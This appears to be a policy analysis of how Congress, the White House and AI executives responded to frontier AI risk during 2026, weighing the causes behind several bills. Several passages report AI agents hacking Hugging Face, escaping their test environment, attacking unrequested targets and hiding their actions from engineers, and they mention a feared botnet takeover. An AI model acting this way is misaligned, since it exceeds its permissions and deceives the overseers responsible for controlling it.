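Congress was working on frontier AI before the public knew of any break-ins. When Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June, Roll Call said it joined the "growing ranks" of AI frameworks on Capitol Hill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its main ideas came from the June draft, so the hack cannot explain them.

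The hack is a better explanation for the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented it as a response to the incident. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so they had probably started earlier and chosen that week to introduce it. Lieu had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside Altman and Amodei, so he was probably convinced of the danger before the hack.

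On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to ask them to pause AI development. He cited the OpenAI hack, similar failures at Anthropic and Meta, and that week's news that AI had helped create new viruses. He also quoted a promise from each company to stop if the danger became too great. Anthropic's promise was the 2023 commitment that it had abandoned in February. Sanders had clearly read what the companies said about risk, but he used it to accuse them of breaking their promises.

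The same day, Casar and 18 other House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They began their letter with the break-ins, which they thought might be a "canary in the coal mine". They then turned to jobs, citing AI chief executives' own predictions of unemployment not seen since the Great Depression as a reason to act. For the risk of catastrophe, they relied on the break-ins rather than a forecast.

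The details made the incidents more disturbing. In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) summarised two reports on the Hugging Face case, one by OpenAI and one by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Hundreds of agents had worked together to escape their test environment, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and tried to hide what they had done from OpenAI's engineers. METR published its findings in late August, when most legislators were away from Washington. But the hack had done little economic damage and hurt nobody, so it put much less pressure on legislators to act than the pandemic or the 2008 financial crisis, to which Congress had responded quickly.

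### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that Coxon had worked there for only four months and gave up his shares on leaving. Anthropic's shares began trading ten weeks later, so giving his up was a costly sign of sincerity. Two researchers who still worked there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that they believed AI could kill everyone.

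Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action over the next three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a temporary select committee on AI. Representative Ro Khanna of California published a plan that included certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Sanders and Casar said they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Moran, who had already sponsored the kill switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

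Some members were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility. The same legislator still liked the idea of a select committee, because its staff could study AI so that other members wouldn't have to.

By 11 September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was circulating a letter asking Johnson to recall the House at once and keep it in session until it had advanced AI safeguards. Whitesides, Trahan and Lieu had signed it. Solender (2026) noted in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* that the House was due to meet for one more week before recessing until 9 November. Johnson planned a vote that week on data centres and electricity bills, but gave no sign of wanting one on AI safety.

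Liccardo's letter also claimed that "AI experts and leading companies" supported reasonable safeguards. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". Amodei had not yet published his essay, but he, Altman and others had requested rules earlier that year, so legislators could already say that the companies were asking for them.

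### The Senate bill that already existed

Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were already negotiating their AI safety bill when Coxon resigned. Gold reported on 10 September that some lawmakers had been "jolted awake" by Coxon's warning, and that the senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Lehane wrote for OpenAI that "the AI policy window is open, for now", using Kingdon's term.

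The senators already had their main provisions and disagreements. In *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) reported that the draft already contained the safety duty, the blocking power and the limits on state laws. Cruz said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing and included cyberattacks among the dangers. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) thought the dispute over how far to go would make an agreement difficult.

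Rozen attributed the pressure on Congress to reports of AI agents hacking other systems and warnings from researchers who had left the companies. Her article appeared the day before Amodei's essay, so it is useful evidence of what people in Washington thought was causing the alarm before they could have read the essay.

### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him to call for a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the Hugging Face incident, a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

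He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 demand for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he thought current models could teach them a great deal, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

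His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without government support.
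3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Congress could write only the first step into a bill straight away. That step also had a precedent, since some bank supervisors already work alongside the employees of the banks they oversee. The second required legislators to decide how fast was too fast, and the third was mainly a job for the president.

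The same day, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries such as China. Amodei had asked for most of this in June.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI. This promise was more informative than Musk's statement because the evaluators might find something embarrassing to OpenAI. Musk sold data centre capacity to Anthropic. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but pointed out that other forces were pushing the companies to go faster.

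Coxon welcomed the essay as a "substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted. Others distrusted it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for an end to open models and for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This criticism is a reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises. Amodei had asked for both on evaluators.

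### How the parties responded

The essay came out on a Saturday, two days before the House returned. Gold and Wu reported that Johnson, speaking to CNN on Sunday, talked of a "partnership" with the companies and played down his own role. On Monday Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". ABC News described him as leading the opposition to the executives' calls for oversight, and reported that Vice President JD Vance had urged caution. The essay had therefore not won over Trump or Johnson, the two Republicans who could do most to get a bill passed.

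Other Republicans were more interested, but they had not waited for Amodei. Hawley had opened his investigation of OpenAI the previous week because of the hack. Cruz and Thune were already negotiating with Klobuchar. Thune's spokesperson had declined to discuss the talks, so it is unclear why Thune joined them.

Democrats mostly wanted faster action. House Democrats met privately on 15 September to discuss AI, and Sanders hosted a briefing with experts for senators the next day. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who was running for re-election, told a rally that he dreaded "the crushing weakness of our politics against the massive stakes of our times". Warner thought Congress acted only after a shock. On 11 September, House Minority Leader Jeffries had not decided whether to support a select committee. Two days later, ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development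 pace* (2026) linked to a report that he was calling on lawmakers to "act urgently". The essay might have encouraged him, as might a week of pressure from his own members.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, showed the clearest sign of the executives' influence. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote on 13 September that experts and executives were warning of serious threats and that "we must heed their call". He thought placing independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising suggestions, and he wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. Amodei had proposed a very similar first step in an essay published the day before. But Schiff had been hearing about the existential threat for years from companies and researchers in his state, so Amodei's essay probably influenced Schiff's choice of remedy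 more than his view of the danger.

Advocates differed in how much weight they gave the executives' statements. On 16 September the coalition behind the ARI letter told senators that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response. It treated the companies' voluntary promises as progress, but only as far as the companies allowed. A day later Carson, ARI's president, gave a fuller list in a business magazine that also included Amodei's and Altman's statements, and argued that this convergence should change the debate.

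### The talks stall and the White House acts

House and Senate leaders did not make time for a vote in response to the alarm. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Senate negotiators were still working out how the duty to build safe products would operate. They might let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

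On 23 September, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders at the United Nations to work together on AI governance, because the technology could outpace people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). Six days later, Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee and wanted a bill, said the two parties still did not agree and that any markup would have to wait for a "lame duck" session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added. His support and a fortnight of warnings from the two CEOs were not enough to get a markup before the election.

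The White House moved faster. On 29 September, 15 days after calling the efforts to limit AI a conspiracy, Trump published his voluntary accord with six companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Hashim and colleagues reported that the task force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

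Amodei more plausibly influenced the White House than Congress. The accord came soon after his essay and shared one of its unusual proposals. Two of the companies that signed had already volunteered for outside evaluators, so Trump could ask for them without meeting resistance. He also met several of the company leaders at the White House that month, and nobody has published a full account of what they told him. The essay is less likely to have influenced the hotline, since Trump announced it around a Chinese state visit that officials must have been preparing for some time.

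Trump's change of tone had limits. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). He had accepted outside audits that companies agreed to, but showed little interest in a demanding law.

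### The election and the new bills

Democrats used the stalled talks to publish their own ideas. On 7 October Cantwell released a framework that gave federal testing a central role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The same day, a House Democrat published draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Neither idea depended on Amodei's essay. Before he published it, Cantwell had asked for tests at the national laboratories and Khanna had asked for companies to face liability.

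Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, as they had promised before the essay appeared. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and certain precursors, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Amodei shared the two legislators' worry about such systems and had asked for a slowdown, but he considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

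The Democrats, the party readier to regulate AI, won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, for reasons that mostly had little to do with the risk of human extinction. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI had decided few races apart from some local contests and ballot measures, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

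On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs's office described it as sweeping and bipartisan. Maloy, who represents Utah, is the only Republican behind any of the three main frontier bills. By 4 December the sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act, had not signed on to the new version, although Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim and colleagues did not include Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's bill among the three proposals they considered serious.

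None of these bills had become law. The open hearings Casar had asked for in August would have let members question the heads of AI companies about the break-ins. In early December, members of both chambers questioned Huang, but about Nvidia chips that might have reached China.

### The requests and the bills

The table sets the main requests that Amodei and Heck made on 12 September against the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

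| Request | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations evaluate models | Independent organisations evaluate models | Government evaluators work inside companies |
| Power to block unsafe models | Yes | Yes; every advanced model needs approval | Yes |
| Common safety standards | No binding federal standards | Licensing system | Government sets binding standards |
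| Limits on the pace of progress | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities |

All three bills let the government block a model. This is little evidence that the essay influenced them, because in 2023 Altman had proposed licences that an agency could revoke, Amodei had asked for blocking powers in June, and the Senate draft contained such a power before 12 September. The MONITOR Act's licensing system also has a more immediate source in the Trump administration's existing practice, which Hashim and colleagues thought the system would in effect formalise.

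The evaluators are more revealing because the idea is more unusual. The SAFE AI Act would put them inside companies, as Amodei proposed, but they would work for the government. This arrangement is closer to the banking example he cited than to his own plan to use independent bodies such as METR. Carson had also suggested on 17 September that independent auditors should work with government examiners. Legislators may therefore have taken the idea of evaluators inside companies from Amodei and the decision to have the government employ them from his critics, or they may have copied bank supervision independently.

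The SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to address pacing directly. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. These powers fit the second step of Amodei's plan, but they could have had other sources. In July, more than 1,200 employees had asked for tools to pace the frontier, and in August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways to do this through American regulation.

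In November Amodei published five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. They closely resemble the SAFE AI Act, though the Act would also hold developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. The Act's sponsors may have listened to him, or he may have moved towards what they were planning. He had a reason to move, because critics had attacked Anthropic's leaked draft in October.

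None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which is a change from Anthropic's October draft and the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues called the change "remarkable". The ARI coalition had asked for it in September, along with mandatory independent evaluations and binding standards set by the government, which only the SAFE AI Act clearly provides. On these points, the bills match the coalition's letter at least as closely as they match Amodei's essay.

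The SAFE AI Act's timetable is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning. Apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028, but Amodei feared that agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027. Legislators who fully accepted his forecast would probably have looked for measures that took effect sooner.

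### Weighing the causes

Most of the early responses in Congress came before the essay. The table lists the clearest examples and the reason members or reporters gave for each. It is not a complete count.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | OpenAI hack |
| Sanders's letter to three companies | 10 August | Break-ins, new viruses, broken promises |
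| House Democrats' request for hearings | 10 August | Break-ins, then forecasts of job losses |
| Luna's call for a special session | 9 September | Anthropic researchers' warnings |
| Hawley's investigation | Week of 7 September | OpenAI hack |
| Liccardo's letter to Johnson | 11 September | Catastrophic risk, after the researchers' warnings |
| Schiff's call for a law on monitors | 13 September | Warnings by experts and executives, rogue agents |

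Only Schiff's article could have been a response to the essay. The others would have happened even if Amodei had published nothing that weekend. Any increase in activity the following week would also be hard to attribute to the essay, because Congress was returning to Washington and would have had more to say about AI anyway.

The Hugging Face incident also makes the essay look more influential than it was. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for writing, and legislators cited it as a reason for acting. If the same event leads an executive to issue a warning and a senator to draft a bill, the warning will come before the bill even if the senator never reads the warning. Alarm in Congress may also have influenced Amodei. He published four days after a former employee accused his company of gambling with people's lives, although Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily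 a direct response.

The hack still does not explain why the alarm peaked in September instead of July. OpenAI had admitted it seven weeks before Coxon resigned, and until then Congress had responded with only a few bills and letters. The August recess explains part of the delay. Coxon's resignation probably explains much of the rest, since members began calling for urgent action within a day of his post, and Solender and Gold both linked those calls to the resignation.

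Coxon could hardly have had this effect alone. People had been leaving AI companies with similar warnings since 2023 without a comparable effect. Coxon told ABC News that he had not expected a big response and took it as a sign that the moment was "ripe". After the break-ins, legislators had a recent example of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, so a claim that might have sounded absurd three years earlier now seemed more plausible, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

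The executives' earlier warnings probably helped too. Coxon's most quoted sentence was about what the people building AI believed, and anyone who doubted him could see that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement. Because the industry's leaders had been asking for rules, Landsman and Liccardo could say that the industry wanted them. But those warnings had been public for more than three years, so they cannot explain the timing. In June Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September, events he had not chosen had made legislators move faster.

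Before the November election, the campaign left the House almost no time to legislate and gave Democrats a reason to save AI for 2027. Representative Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that it should be a top priority for the next Congress, and attacked Republicans for doing nothing. After the election, Democrats could write bills without first satisfying Republican negotiators who wanted to limit state laws. The change of control therefore explains the disappearance of preemption better than the essay, the hack or the resignation does. It explains the detailed provisions on evaluators and pacing less well, because the campaign was about other subjects.

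Hashim gave a similar account in October. He wrote that AI safety was a much less prominent political issue when Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill in July, and that a summer of rogue AI incidents and "employees warning of disaster" had changed this. He did not mention the chief executives as a cause, and he was writing to complain that one of them had just offered Congress a weaker bill.

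The main effect of Amodei's essay was probably to spread the idea of embedded evaluators. Schiff took up a very similar idea the next day, Altman promised to adopt it, the White House accord included something like it within three weeks, and the SAFE AI Act would make it compulsory. The essay may also have reassured cautious members that regulation would not ruin the industry, but there is less evidence for this. The early Republican voices, Luna and Moran, spoke up before Amodei published the essay, and Maloy joined the SAFE AI Act only after the incidents, the resignation and an election her party had lost. The executives' support may have hardened some opposition, since Trump's attack came two days after the essay.

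The sponsors' offices could settle part of this by publishing dated drafts of their bills. If Schiff or Jacobs had a draft from before 12 September that placed evaluators inside the companies, Amodei would lose his best claim to have influenced the text. If the idea first appeared in drafts from the following week, the essay would probably be the best explanation.
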